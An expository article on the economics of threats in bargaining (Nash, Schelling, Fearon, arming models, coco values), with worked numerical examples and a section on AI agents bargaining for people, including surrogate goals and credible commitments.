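# Bargaining losses from threats between agents, and how they are measured

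## What a threat costs, and to whom

In bargaining theory, a threat is an announcement by one party that it will harm another unless the other gives something up. Economists and military strategists worked out much of the theory in the 1950s, with strikes, tariffs and nuclear deterrence in mind, and researchers have since applied it to AI systems that bargain for people. The party under threat may give in and lose what it hands over. Or it may refuse, and the threatener may then carry out the threat, usually harming itself too, which leaves both worse off than if there had been no threat. The size of the loss depends on whose losses one counts and what one compares them with.

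### A threat to advertise

*Implementing surrogate goals for safer bargaining in LLM-based agents* (Oesterheld, Riché and colleagues, 2026) describes a case in which Alice, whose firm competes with Bob's in a local market, announces that she will spend 100 dollars on negative advertisements about his business unless he leaves the market. Suppose that leaving would move 40 dollars of business from Bob to Alice, and that the advertisements would do Bob 200 dollars of harm.

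Alice is the threatener and Bob is the target. She demands 40 dollars (R), and if Bob yields, that sum is his concession loss. If he refuses and she runs the advertisements, this is an executed threat, which costs Bob 200 dollars (the harm, T) and Alice 100 dollars (her own cost, C). Their joint loss is the total value they lose together, after transfers between them cancel out. It is 300 dollars if Alice executes the threat, and zero if Bob yields and she receives every dollar he gives up.

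If the advertisements would win Alice enough customers to pay for themselves, she would run them anyway, and telling Bob so would only inform him of her plans. It would not be a threat in this sense. The economist Thomas Schelling drew this distinction in *The Strategy of Conflict*, first published in 1960. Schelling (1980) describes the harder kind of threat as one the threatener has no incentive to carry out, either before the event or after. Alice wants the 40 dollars of business but has no use for the advertisements, and if the threat works she never has to buy them.

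Once Bob has refused, Alice gains nothing by spending the 100 dollars, and Bob can see that. Ellsberg (1968), in *The Theory and Practice of Blackmail*, called this a built-in implausibility, because the threatened act is normally costly or irrational to perform. Game theorists reach the same conclusion by reasoning backwards from the last move. Alice does better then by keeping her money, so Bob refuses and the threat is pointless. Clifton (2020), in *Cooperation, Conflict, and Transformative Artificial Intelligence*, notes that on this analysis rational agents in a one-off encounter never carry out threats.

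Real threateners sometimes carry out their threats, so the backward induction argument must be leaving out credibility, which Clifton defines as whether one agent has reason to believe that another will do what it says. Ellsberg listed four ways to make a threat credible: the threatener can bind itself irrevocably, stake something it would lose by backing down, leave the victim unsure what would be rational, or appear to be irrational. Reputation can also make a threat credible, since a threatener who follows through today will find later victims easier to persuade.

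*Surrogate goals and private information* (Baumann, 2019) assumes that Bob does not know how much the advertisements would harm Alice once her reputation and the reactions of third parties are included, so he can only assign a probability e to her going ahead if he refuses. He loses the demand, R, if he yields, and an average of eT if he refuses, where T is the harm to him from the threat being carried out. If he minimises expected loss, he yields when R is less than eT. With a demand of 40 and a harm of 200, the break-even probability is 40/200, or 20%.

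That ratio varies a good deal among examples in the literature. In *Heuristics to assess the feasibility of threats*, each side owns 10,000 dollars, and the threatener has a button that would destroy all of the target's money but cost her 500 dollars. She asks for 1,000 dollars not to press it. Clifton's threat game has smaller and more even stakes, measured in units of utility.

| Case | Demand (R) | Harm to target (T) | Cost to threatener (C) | Break-even chance of execution (R/T) | Joint loss if executed |
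|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Advertisements | 40 | 200 | 100 | 20% | 300 |
| Button, in *Heuristics to assess the feasibility of threats* | 1,000 | 10,000 | 500 | 10% | 10,500 |
| Threat game in Clifton | 5 | 10 | 2 | 50% | 12 |

A threat that backs a modest demand with an enormous harm can work even if the target thinks it is unlikely to be carried out. Such a threat also destroys the most if carried out. Pressing the button destroys more than ten times what its owner asked for.

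### Adding up the loss

Let q be the chance that Bob refuses, and let e still be the chance that Alice carries out her threat after a refusal. Suppose q is 0.3 and e is 0.2.

| Outcome | Probability | Bob (target) | Alice (threatener) | Together |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bob yields | 0.70 | −40 | +40 | 0 |
| Bob refuses, Alice backs down | 0.24 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Bob refuses, Alice advertises | 0.06 | −200 | −100 | −300 |
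| Expected value | | −40 | +22 | −18 |

The target expects to lose (1 − q)R + qeT, which is 28 dollars in concessions plus 12 dollars in harm, or 40 dollars in all. The expected joint loss is qe(T + C), or 0.06 times 300, which is 18 dollars. This joint loss is also called the expected cost of conflict. It equals the probability that bargaining fails (0.3) times the average joint loss when it does (60 dollars, since Alice carries out the threat after one refusal in five).

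The two totals measure different things and can move in opposite directions. Most of Bob's expected loss, 28 dollars of the 40, comes from giving in, which adds nothing to the joint loss. Suppose Alice finds a way to look more determined, so that e rises to 0.5, and Bob responds by refusing only one time in twenty. His expected loss rises to 43 dollars, but the joint loss falls to 7.50 because the advertisements now hardly ever run. Schelling observed that a threatener is less likely to have to follow through when it is more certain that she will. The change is an improvement if only waste matters, even though Bob is worse off.

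With the starting numbers, Bob is exactly at his break-even point when e = 0.2, so he expects to lose 40 dollars whether he always yields, always refuses or tosses a coin. The joint loss, however, is 60 times q, so it ranges from nothing to 60 dollars depending on how often he refuses, and Alice bears all of the variation. She profits from the threat as long as Bob refuses less than two-thirds of the time. A target in Bob's position has no reason of his own to prefer yielding, which is one reason why explaining q requires a separate model.

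These figures rest on several simplifying assumptions, and the easiest to doubt is that a concession transfers value without destroying any. If the business Bob gives up is worth 40 dollars to him but only 30 to Alice, each concession destroys 10 dollars of value, and the expected joint loss rises from 18 to 25 dollars. The joint loss also covers only Alice and Bob, so it leaves out Bob's customers, who may lose from having one fewer seller, and the newspaper that sells the advertising, which gains.

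If Alice follows through for the sake of her reputation, her net cost is below 100 dollars, because she recovers part of the money later through concessions from future targets. A wider account would count those concessions as the targets' losses. Baumann also worries, in *Using surrogate goals to deflect threats*, that an extortionist who collects resources may become more powerful, an effect left out of any tally that treats every concession as a harmless transfer.

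### Compared with what?

The figures of 40 and 18 dollars both compare the outcome with what would have happened if Alice had never made the threat. This is the natural baseline for measuring the harm from extortion, and it is the one a victim has in mind.

A second baseline is a Pareto efficient agreement, in which nobody can be made better off without making somebody else worse off. In *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI*, Hammond, Chan and colleagues (2025) define conflict as any inefficient outcome between parties whose interests partly overlap and partly diverge. Running the advertisements is inefficient because both Alice and Bob would prefer almost any other outcome. If Bob hands over the 40 dollars instead, the outcome is efficient, because the only way to make him better off is to take money back from Alice. By this definition, a market in which every target gave in at once would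 have no conflict, even though it would have a great deal of extortion.

The pair's loss is still 18 dollars compared with an efficient agreement. Bob's own loss now depends on which efficient agreement is used for the comparison, because some treat him better than others. Suppose he could settle in advance by paying Alice x dollars. He expects to lose 40 dollars if the threat plays out, so he gains from any settlement below 40. Alice expects to make 22, so she gains from any settlement above 22. The range between these amounts is 18 dollars wide, the same as the joint loss, because that is the amount they expect to save by settling and can divide between them.

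The third baseline is default play, which is what the two agents would get by bargaining in their usual way, including any threats and breakdowns. Here that is −40 for Bob and +22 for Alice. Because this baseline already includes the existing threat, the threat counts as costing nothing, and comparing against it shows only the effect of a change. If a device made the advertisements harmless to Bob without changing anyone's choices, he would still expect to lose 28 dollars compared with a world free of threats, but he would be 12 dollars better off than under default play.

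Default play is the right baseline for judging a new way of bargaining, because no designer can offer a client a world without threats. It is also the hardest baseline to determine. The size of a demand is known from the demand itself, but default play depends on q and e, which depend on how the agents think. Clifton suggests some substitutes, such as the payoffs the agents would reach if each had learned to play independently, but these substitutes can differ from one another.

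### Where a bargain might settle

Efficiency does not determine which settlement between 22 and 40 dollars the two would choose. This is a bargaining problem, in which two parties can both gain from more than one agreement but have conflicting interests over which to choose. The best-known solution, from Nash's *The Bargaining Problem* (1950), selects the outcome that maximises the product of the two parties' gains over the disagreement point, which is the payoffs they get if they reach no agreement.

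The product follows from four conditions that a reasonable solution should meet. No other available outcome should be better for both parties. If the situation is symmetric, the two should gain equally. Removing options the parties would not have chosen should not change the solution, and neither should changing the units in which each side measures its utility.

In his proof, Nash rescales the two utilities so that the outcome that maximizes their product sits at (1, 1). Because the parties can agree to lotteries over outcomes, the set of available outcomes is convex, so no outcome in it has utilities that sum to more than 2. The set therefore fits inside a symmetric square with (1, 1) on its edge. Within the square, the first two conditions force the choice of (1, 1). Cutting the square back to the original set removes only unchosen outcomes, so (1, 1) remains the choice.

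When the parties can pay each other money, the rule gives both the same profit. If default play is the disagreement point for Alice and Bob, a payment of x dollars gives Bob a gain of 40 − x and Alice a gain of x − 22. The product of their gains is largest at x = 31, where each is 9 dollars better off.

If the disagreement point is instead a flat refusal by Bob, he expects to lose 40 dollars (a 20% chance of losing 200) and Alice expects to lose 20. The gains from a payment of x are then 40 − x for Bob and x + 20 for Alice, and the Nash solution drops to 10 dollars. Bob's fallback is −40 in both calculations, so the payment falls by two thirds only because Alice's fallback changes from +22 to −20. Baumann's model uses the second kind of disagreement point, with the harm and the cost both scaled by how credible the threat is. He concedes that the right choice is debatable, which makes any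 estimate of what a threat extracts uncertain too.

The theory also may not apply here. Nash assumed in 1950 that neither party could affect the other's well-being without the other's consent, which rules out hostile advertising. *Two-Person Cooperative Games* (Nash, 1953) extended the theory to situations involving threats. The 1950 paper also assumed that the bargainers were highly rational, equally skilled and fully informed about each other's preferences. People do not reliably meet these conditions. Clifton cites experiments in which human subjects often settled on other divisions, so the Nash solution is better used as a reference point than as a prediction.

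### Agents that bargain for people

Everything so far applies to human bargainers as well as to AI systems. The question has come up for AI because people may soon hand this sort of bargaining to software, and Clifton expects machines to differ from human negotiators in ways that directly affect threats. They may be better at making credible commitments and at modelling each other, and they may be able to modify themselves or build successors.

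Schelling had already described the advantage of negotiating through an agent whose instructions are difficult or impossible to change, if the other side can see this. An AI agent with fixed and inspectable instructions would fit that description rather well. Humans have a harder time using the law to commit themselves to threats because, as Clifton observes, a threatener typically cannot arrange to be locked up for failing to carry one out.

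Hammond and colleagues call the power to commit "dual-use". A ransomware gang can extort more effectively if it can prove that it will restore the victim's files on payment, because the victim has more reason to trust it. The same power would let honest parties make agreements that they could not otherwise rely on. They also list rigidity as a risk. A commitment may be credible only to the extent that no human can cancel it, which gives people a reason to delegate but removes their last chance to back down. In early 2025 they judged that agents with such powers were not yet widespread, and much of this is therefore still an argument about incentives.

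Delegation also makes it harder to say who a threat harms. Clifton distinguishes threats against an AI delegate's own objectives, for instance against its resources, from threats against what its human overseer values, and thinks the second kind might be much worse. For example, if Bob's software refuses Alice's demand, it is Bob who suffers the advertisements.

### Two meanings of "bargaining loss"

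That gap between the agent and its principal can also be used to protect the principal. Several proposals would change how an agent responds to threats so that a refusal does less damage. One is to give the agent a surrogate goal, an added goal that is harmless to violate and is meant to attract threats that would otherwise target what the principal cares about. In work on such designs, "bargaining loss" has taken on a second, narrower meaning.

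In the broad sense, the bargaining loss is everything a threat costs, which is 40 dollars for Bob or 18 dollars for the pair. In the narrow sense, which comes from Baumann's 2019 model, the expected bargaining loss of a design is the extra concession a target expects to make because it adopted that design. A design that makes threats less dangerous to the target may also make them more attractive to the threatener, and the target may then have to concede more.

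Suppose the device that makes the advertisements harmless to Bob also raises what Alice gets when his agent yields, from 40 dollars to 45, without changing the probabilities. Bob's expected concession rises from 28 dollars to 31.50. His bargaining loss in the broad sense falls from 40 dollars to 31.50, and in the narrow sense it is 3.50. The device saves him 12 dollars in expected harm but adds 3.50 to his expected concessions, so he is 8.50 better off. The joint loss falls from 18 dollars to 6, and the remaining 6 is Alice's wasted spending. The joint loss excludes the 3.50 because that money goes to Alice.

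## What threats extract without being carried out

Alice can gain by threatening to run her advertisements, without running them, because the terms of a settlement depend on what each side would get if talks failed (the disagreement point). A threat that would hurt Bob more than Alice if carried out therefore moves the settlement in her favour, even if both are sure they will settle. Nash's 1950 solution took the disagreement point as given, but in 1953 he let the parties choose it.

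### Choosing the disagreement point

*Cooperative Strategic Games* (Kohlberg and Neyman, 2017) describes Nash's 1953 model as a competitive stage followed by a cooperative one. Each party first declares a threat, which is what it will do if negotiations break down, and the two threats determine the disagreement point. The parties then coordinate on an efficient outcome and share the gains over that point. Nash assumed that they could enforce whatever they agreed, and the threats must also be binding. Game theorists call this bargaining with variable threats.

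The result is simple when the parties can pay each other money, or in the jargon when utility is transferable. Let V be the most the two can earn together, and let the threats leave them with d1 and d2 if talks fail. Agreement then gains them V − d1 − d2. Each takes half of that on top of its own fallback, so player 1 receives

d1 + (V − d1 − d2)/2 = (V + d1 − d2)/2

and player 2 receives (V − d1 + d2)/2. For a given V, the shares depend only on the difference between the two fallbacks.

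Suppose that Bob (player 1) and Alice (player 2) could earn 100 dollars from a joint venture and nothing without it. With a disagreement point of (0, 0), each gets 50. Now Alice commits to running an advertising campaign if talks fail, which would cost Bob 40 dollars and her 10. The disagreement point moves to (−40, −10), so Bob's share falls to (100 − 40 + 10)/2, or 35, and Alice's rises to 65. The venture still earns the full 100 dollars and the campaign never runs, but the threat has cost Bob 15 dollars.

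Those 15 dollars are half the difference between the harm to Bob and the cost to Alice. In general, a threat that the threatener is certain to carry out extracts (T − C)/2, whatever V is. The original campaign would extract (200 − 100)/2, or 50 dollars, which is more than Alice demanded. The owner of the button could hold out for 4,750 dollars instead of 1,000. If the threatener will follow through only with probability e, the amount shrinks to e(T − C)/2. For the original campaign at 20%, this is 10 dollars, the same settlement that Baumann's kind of disagreement point produced.

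Alice therefore wants the threat whose harm to its target most exceeds its harm to her. She can choose one that would hurt her badly because she does not expect to carry it out. A threat that would hurt her more than its target is useless to her. Kohlberg and Neyman give an example in which two players can have 3 each, but the first could instead force an outcome of 0 for herself and 1 for the other. She would lose 3 to inflict a loss of 2, so the split stays at 3 each.

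Bob can choose a threat too. He wants to raise d1 − d2 and Alice wants to lower it, so the choice of threats is a zero-sum game, in which one side's gain equals the other's loss. If Bob can answer with a campaign that would cost Alice 40 and him 10, the disagreement point becomes (−50, −50) and they are back to 50 each. The two threats cancel out in the settlement, but a breakdown would now cost the pair 200 dollars instead of 100.

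An advantage in threats can be hard to spot. In another example from Kohlberg and Neyman, player 1 chooses a row and player 2 a column. The top row pays (2, 1) or (−1, −2), depending on the column, and the bottom row pays (−2, −1) or (1, 2). Nash's solution splits the maximum total of 3 into (2, 1) rather than equally, even though the available payoffs look symmetrical and each player can guarantee herself 0. Player 1 gets more because the top row leaves her exactly one unit ahead whatever player 2 does, while player 2 has no column that always leaves her ahead.

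A target may even do worse than if the two had never bargained. Treutlein (2023), in *Modeling evidential cooperation in large worlds*, gives a game in which both players get 3 if each does what is best for itself. One player can commit to an action that would cut her own payoff to 2 and the other's to −3. If they bargain from this threat point, the threatener gets 4.75 and the target gets 2.5, whereas the same bargaining rule applied from (3, 3) would give them 4 each. Treutlein doubts that the threat point is the right place to start, partly because people often cannot commit to such actions. He also thinks it reasonable for rational agents to refuse to give in to such coercion.

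### Cooperation and advantage

Kalai and Kalai (2011), in *Cooperation in Strategic Games Revisited*, separate what the parties gain by cooperating from what one of them gains by being in a stronger position. They divide any two-player game with transferable utility into two parts. In the cooperative part, both players receive the average of their payoffs, so their interests coincide. In the competitive part, each receives half the difference between her own payoff and her opponent's, so the game is zero-sum. A player's cooperative-competitive value, or "coco value", is the highest available average plus the most she can guarantee herself in the competitive part. Bob's coco value against the small campaign is 50 − 15 = 35.

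In their main example, two hot-dog vendors each choose between the airport, where customers want 40 hot dogs a day, and the beach, where they want 100. Vendor 1 makes $1 on each hot dog, and vendor 2 makes $2. If they choose the same place, they split the customers.

| Vendor 1 | Vendor 2 | Profits (1, 2) | Average | Vendor 1's advantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Airport | Airport | 20, 40 | 30 | −10 |
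| Airport | Beach | 40, 200 | 120 | −80 |
| Beach | Airport | 100, 80 | 90 | +10 |
| Beach | Beach | 50, 100 | 75 | −25 |

The vendors' average payoff is highest, at 120 dollars, when vendor 1 goes to the airport and earns 40 and vendor 2 goes to the beach and earns 200. In the competitive part, vendor 1 does better at the beach wherever vendor 2 goes, and vendor 2's best reply is to go there too, which gives vendor 1 −25. The coco value is therefore 120 − 25 = 95 for vendor 1 and 120 + 25 = 145 for vendor 2. To reach it, they take the locations with the highest average, and vendor 2 pays 55 dollars to vendor 1.

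Nash's formula gives the same answer, with V = 240 and a disagreement point of (50, 100). Kalai and Kalai point out that all the major variable-threat solutions coincide when utility is transferable, so the choice among them does not affect the calculation of how much a threat extracts.

The "threat" in this example is only to go to the beach, which both vendors would do anyway if they failed to agree. Vendor 2's extra 25 dollars come from a better profit margin, and few people would call them extortion. The coco value includes advantages from every source, hostile or not. Isolating the hostile part requires deciding what would have happened by default, and Treutlein notes that the line between extortion and fair trade depends on that decision.

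Private information is also an advantage. In a second version of the game, the beach has demand for 200 hot dogs on sunny days and none on cloudy days. The two are equally likely, and only vendor 1 knows the weather in advance. Average demand is the same as before, but vendor 1's coco value rises to 115 and vendor 2's stays at 145. Vendor 1's knowledge adds 20 dollars to what the pair can earn. She gets 10 dollars as her half of the increase, and the other 10 because she would now compete better if they failed to agree.

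Kalai and Kalai intend the value mainly as a guide for an arbitrator, not as a description of how people behave. There is some evidence that strength does shift real settlements. In an experiment by Herbst, Konrad and Morath (2017), players with unequal fighting strengths bargained under the threat of conflict. The outcomes reflected the inequality, but conflict also became more likely when the players set their own demands.

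### What it costs to stay credible

Declaring a threat is free in Nash's model. A real threatener often has to spend money before anyone believes her, for instance by booking advertising space, and she does not get it back if the target gives in. The same is true of the money countries spend on armies and litigants spend on lawyers.

Garfinkel and Skaperdas (2006), in *Economics of Conflict*, review models of this spending, which economists call arming whether or not it involves weapons. In a simple version, two sides contest a prize worth V. Before they bargain, they spend G1 and G2 on arms. If they fight, side 1 wins with probability p = G1/(G1 + G2), and the winner takes the fraction f of the prize that survives the fighting. Side 1 can therefore expect pfV from a fight. A settlement saves the (1 − f)V that fighting would destroy, and if the sides split this surplus equally, side 1 ends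 up with

pfV + (1 − f)V/2 − G1.

Another dollar of arms for side 1 raises p by G2/(G1 + G2)². Side 1 keeps buying until the last dollar brings in one dollar, which happens when fV × G2/(G1 + G2)² = 1. Side 2 faces the same problem, so both sides spend the same amount, G. The condition then reduces to fV/(4G) = 1, which gives G = fV/4.

With V = 100 and f = 0.6, each side spends 15 dollars on arms. They never fight, and they split the prize 50–50, as they would have without arms. But the 30 dollars spent on arms are lost, leaving each side with 35. Neither side gains by disarming alone, because an unarmed side facing a rival with 15 dollars' worth of arms would get only half of the surplus saved by not fighting, or 20 dollars.

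The expected cost of conflict in this example is zero because bargaining never fails. A measure of only that cost would miss the 30 dollars, which are also a joint loss, like the damage from an executed threat.

| Fraction of the prize that survives a fight (f) | Total spent on arms | Left for each side after settling | Joint loss if they fought instead |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 50 | 25 | 50 |
| 0.6 | 30 | 35 | 70 |
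| 0.2 | 10 | 45 | 90 |

Arming falls as fighting becomes more destructive, because there is less to win by force. Making conflict safer therefore increases arming. Raising f from 0.6 to 0.8 would save 20 dollars if the sides fought, but they would spend 10 dollars more on arms either way. If they never fought, they would be 10 dollars poorer. Arming also rises in proportion to the value of the prize.

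These results depend on f being fixed. With a fixed f, a side buys the same quantity of arms whether it expects to fight or to split the surplus, because the last dollar adds the same amount to pfV either way. In *Endogenous Destruction in Conflict*, Chang and Luo (2017) instead assume that destruction grows with the quantity of arms. This gives a side that plans to fight, but not one that plans to settle, a reason to buy fewer arms, because its own weapons would destroy part of the prize. In their model, guarding a settlement always takes more arms than fighting, and both sides do better by fighting if it destroys little enough. The practical importance of this result is uncertain. Smith and colleagues (2014), whose experiment Chang and Luo summarise, found less conflict when destruction depended on arms than when it did not.

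### Which bargaining rules waste least

Each side arms to improve its share, so a rule that gives arms less influence should reduce the waste. If the two sides divided the whole 100 dollars in proportion to their chances of winning, arms would affect all of it instead of only the 60 dollars that would survive a fight. Each side would then spend 25 dollars on arms instead of 15. Garfinkel and Skaperdas also find more arming under proportional division, in a model where arms use up resources that could have gone into production.

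*Comparing Bargaining Solutions in the Shadow of Conflict* (Anbarci, Skaperdas and Syropoulos, 2002) ranked three rules from bargaining theory. In its model, two agents claim the same land. Each divides its labour between making guns and consumer goods, and they then divide the land by a rule both knew in advance.

The split-the-surplus rule gives both agents the same gain over their threat payoffs, which are what they would expect from fighting. The equal-sacrifice rule makes both agents fall short of their ideal payoffs by the same amount. An agent's ideal payoff is the most it could get while leaving its rival no worse off than in a fight. The Kalai–Smorodinsky solution lies between the other two solutions, at the efficient point on the straight line from the threat payoffs to the ideal payoffs.

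If the agents are identical, they make the most guns under split-the-surplus, fewer under Kalai–Smorodinsky and the fewest under equal sacrifice. Each gets half the land under every rule, so the rules differ only in how much labour goes into guns. The agents' payoffs are therefore highest under equal sacrifice, lower under Kalai–Smorodinsky and lowest under split-the-surplus.

The ranking depends on who bears the loss from making a gun. Under split-the-surplus, a gun shrinks the surplus that both agents share, but only its owner gets a better threat payoff. Under equal sacrifice, making a gun directly lowers its owner's ideal payoff, and the owner benefits only indirectly, because the gun also lowers the rival's ideal payoff.

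The ranking sometimes failed in numerical tests by Anbarci and colleagues, but only when the agents were substantially unequal. In those cases, no rule was best for both agents. The researchers left out Nash's solution because it was hard to compare analytically, but reported that in simulations it behaved most like Kalai–Smorodinsky.

The ranking also depends on diminishing returns to land. When the parties can transfer value one for one, each side's ideal payoff is V minus the other's threat payoff, so the equal-sacrifice and equal-gain rules produce the same division. Switching between them would therefore save none of the 30 dollars in the example above.

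*Rules for Dividing a Disputed Resource* extends the comparison to agents who can also trade with each other. If the gains from trade are large, either equal sacrifice or split-the-surplus can support peace with no arms, while Nash bargaining always leads to some arming.

Anbarci and colleagues conclude that diplomats who condemn threats while their own governments arm may be hypocritical, but that a custom of giving threats little weight in negotiations gives everyone less reason to prepare them.

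### Whether a transfer is a loss

The 15 dollars Bob gave up under the small campaign went to Alice, so how much of that sum counts as a loss depends on how one weighs their welfare. The designer of Bob's bargaining agent should count all 15 dollars, and a regulator who cares equally about both parties should count none. An observer who thinks a dollar does half as much good in Alice's hands as in Bob's would put the loss at 7.50 dollars.

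Even the impartial regulator has to consider whether the payment will lead to more threats. The prospect of 15 dollars gives Alice a reason to spend money on making her threat credible. If she spends 12 dollars, she comes out 3 dollars ahead, Bob loses 15, and together they are 12 dollars worse off. In the arming example, both sides spend money to shift the division and neither succeeds, so the money is wasted. The objection is stronger where an advantage costs nothing to acquire and nobody can copy it, as with the hot-dog vendor's better margin.

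Kohlberg and Neyman extend Nash's solution to many players and use it to estimate how tempting it can be to exploit the power to block production. In their example, a large population can produce only if an official approves. Suppose the official forms a coalition with a fraction x of the population. If the coalition allows production, it gets x and everyone else gets 1 − x, so it comes out ahead by 2x − 1. If it blocks production, everyone gets nothing. Its threat is therefore worth 2x − 1 when x is above one half and zero otherwise, which averages one quarter over all values of x. By this calculation, the official's position is worth 25% of everything the population produces.

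If two officials must both approve, their positions together are worth 42% of output, and the officials' share approaches the whole output as more approvals are required. If approval from either of two officials is enough, the share drops to about a twelfth, because the population can play them off against each other. Total output is the same in all these cases, so the joint loss is zero, but people will compete much harder for a post worth a quarter of output than for one worth a twelfth.

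Punishment sharply lowers the value of such a post. If an official who refuses approval without good reason can expect a penalty equal to a fraction c of the lost output, the value of the post is multiplied by (1 − c)². An expected penalty of half the lost output would cut the single official's share from 25% to about 6%.

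## The expected cost of conflict

The parties always settle in Nash's model of threats and in the simple arming model, but real bargaining sometimes fails. The expected cost of conflict is the chance that bargaining fails times the average joint loss when it does. This came to 18 dollars for Alice's advertising threat, but the calculation assumed that Bob would refuse three times in ten. It did not explain why two people who both know that the advertisements are wasteful would ever let them run.

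### Why wasteful conflict happens

Fearon asked the same question about states in *Rationalist Explanations for War* (1995). Suppose two states are dividing 100 dollars and can go to war instead. War costs each side 20 dollars and gives each an even chance of taking the whole sum, so its expected value to each is 50 − 20 = 30 dollars. Any split that gives each side more than 30 dollars is therefore better for both than war. These splits form the bargaining range, whose width of 40 dollars equals the combined cost of the war.

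A bargaining range exists as long as neither side enjoys gambling for its own sake and the parties can divide whatever they are fighting over. Fearon doubts that indivisible prizes explain many wars, because the parties can usually add money to a deal or draw lots. He notes that Mafia bosses have used lotteries to share out construction contracts.

He puts more weight on private information, which each side may have about its own strength or willingness to fight. If both states in the example were sure of winning, each would value war at 80 dollars, and no split of the 100 dollars could satisfy them both. Ignorance alone doesn't explain war, because the two could share what they know and avoid its cost. But each also has a reason to lie. If some announcement by Bob would make Alice demand less, Bob would make it whether or not it was true, so Alice learns nothing from it.

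In July 1914 the Russian foreign minister warned the German ambassador that Russia would not tolerate military measures against Serbia. German leaders largely discounted the warning because they expected Russia to make such threats whether or not it meant to fight. Mobilising troops is more convincing, since a state that did not mean to fight would hesitate to do it, but mobilisation can itself make war more likely.

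Conflict can also happen when both sides know everything. In *When would AGIs engage in conflict?*, Clifton lists two further causes: agents may be unable to commit to a peaceful deal, or they may make commitments that turn out to be incompatible.

*Causes of War* (Baliga and Sjöström, 2024) models the inability to commit using a power that is growing stronger. Suppose Alice and Bob dispute a territory that yields 10 dollars a year, and each year of delay reduces the value of income by 10%, so owning the territory forever is worth 100 dollars. Bob would have a 30% chance of winning a war for it this year and a 50% chance next year. He can therefore insist next year on a share worth about 50 dollars then, or 45 dollars today, whereas a war now would leave him with 30 dollars on average. He cannot credibly promise not to use his new strength. Even if he gives Alice all of this year's income,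 she does better to attack now, provided the war would cost the two of them less than about 15 dollars in total.

### A take-it-or-leave-it demand

Private information is the easiest of these causes to quantify. In Fearon's model, Alice makes one demand, and Bob either accepts it or fights. The prize is worth 1, and Alice would win a fight with probability *p*. Fighting would cost Alice *a* and Bob *b*. Only Bob knows *b*, but Alice knows that it is equally likely to lie anywhere between 0 and *m*.

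If Alice demands a share x, Bob can accept 1 − x or fight for an expected 1 − p − b. He fights if b is less than x − p. Let y stand for x − p, the amount by which Alice's demand exceeds her chance of winning. Bob then fights with probability y/m. Alice gets p + y if he accepts and p − a on average if he fights, so she can expect

p + y(1 − y/m) − ay/m.

A larger y brings her more when Bob accepts but makes him more likely to fight. Economists call this the risk-reward trade-off. The derivative of Alice's payoff with respect to y is 1 − 2y/m − a/m, which is zero when y = (m − a)/2. As long as a is below m and the demand is no more than the whole prize, she therefore asks for

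x = p + (m − a)/2,

and conflict occurs with probability (m − a)/2m.

Bob fights only if his cost is below y, so his average cost in a fight is y/2, or (m − a)/4. Adding Alice's cost gives the average joint loss, and multiplying by the probability of conflict gives the expected cost of conflict:

(m − a)/2m × [a + (m − a)/4] = (m − a)(m + 3a)/8m.

Suppose the prize is 100 dollars, Alice's chance of winning is 50%, her cost of fighting is 10 dollars and Bob's is between 0 and 40 dollars. She demands 65 dollars. Bob fights 37.5% of the time, and the average fight costs them a combined 17.50 dollars. The expected cost of conflict is 6.56 dollars, or about 6.6% of the prize.

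Alice could have avoided the risk of a fight by asking for 50 dollars, which Bob would accept no matter what his cost was. By asking for 65 dollars instead, she gains 5.63 dollars on average and Bob loses 12.19. The difference of 6.56 dollars is the average amount destroyed by fighting. Alice takes the risk because Bob bears part of that loss and she collects the larger concession whenever he gives in.

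If Alice knew Bob's cost, she would demand exactly as much as he was willing to give up, and they would never fight. Her average demand would be 70 dollars, leaving Bob with 30. If his cost stays private, Bob can expect 37.81 dollars, even after losses from fights. Revealing it would save the pair 6.56 dollars but leave Bob 7.81 dollars worse off, so he has good reason not to tell her.

### Cheaper conflict can cost more

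The next table varies Alice's cost and keeps everything else the same.

| Alice's cost of conflict (a) | Her demand | Probability of conflict | Average joint loss in a conflict | Expected cost of conflict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 70.00 | 50% | 10.00 | 5.00 |
| 10 | 65.00 | 37.5% | 17.50 | 6.56 |
| 13.33 | 63.33 | 33.3% | 20.00 | 6.67 |
| 20 | 60.00 | 25% | 25.00 | 6.25 |
| 30 | 55.00 | 12.5% | 32.50 | 4.06 |
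| 40 | 50.00 | 0% | – | 0 |

As Alice's cost of conflict rises, she demands less and fights become rarer, but each fight does more damage. The extra damage outweighs the drop in frequency when her cost is low, but not when it is high. The derivative of (m − a)(m + 3a) with respect to a is 2m − 6a, so the expected cost of conflict peaks at a = m/3, where it equals m/6.

Cutting Alice's cost of conflict from 30 dollars to 20 would raise the expected loss from 4.06 dollars to 6.25, because she would demand more. An agent protected from the costs of conflict might do the same. Cutting her cost further, from 10 dollars to nothing, would reduce the expected loss to 5 dollars even though conflicts would become more common, so the number of conflicts is a poor measure of how much they cost.

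Increasing m widens the range of Bob's possible costs of fighting and raises their average, so Alice demands more. If a and m both double, the probability of conflict stays at 37.5% and the expected loss doubles.

The uniform distribution makes the algebra easy, but Fearon found that Alice's best demand carries some risk of war under very broad conditions, provided her own costs are not too large. The lecture notes *Partial Information and the Puzzle of War* consider the case in which Bob's cost could be as large as the whole prize. Averaged over all possible values of Alice's strength and cost, the probability of war is about 21%. It rises to 34% if each side also has a private estimate of its chance of winning. Both figures assume that every combination of values is equally likely. The second also assumes that the two estimates are unrelated, which builds in a good deal of disagreement.

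### Commitments that collide

In Fearon's model, only Alice can make a demand that she will not withdraw. Schelling considered what happens when both sides can. He compared it to haggling by letter, where each party may post a final offer before the other's arrives.

Vincent Crawford turned this idea into a formal model in 1982, and Tore Ellingsen and Topi Miettinen developed it in 2008. In the version that Baliga and Sjöström present, each of two players holds part of a prize and decides whether to challenge the other for more. A challenge is an attempt to make a binding commitment, such as moving troops into disputed land, and it succeeds with probability q. If only one player becomes committed, the other can give in or fight. If both become committed, their demands are incompatible and they fight.

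Suppose that Alice and Bob hold 50 dollars each, that either would win a fight half the time, that a fight costs each of them 20 dollars, and that q is one half. Fighting is worth 50 − 20 = 30 dollars to each. A player who alone becomes committed can therefore demand 70 dollars and get it. These are Alice's expected payoffs, before subtracting the cost of making the attempt:

| | Bob challenges | Bob does not |
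|---|---|---|
| Alice challenges | 45 | 60 |
| Alice does not | 40 | 50 |

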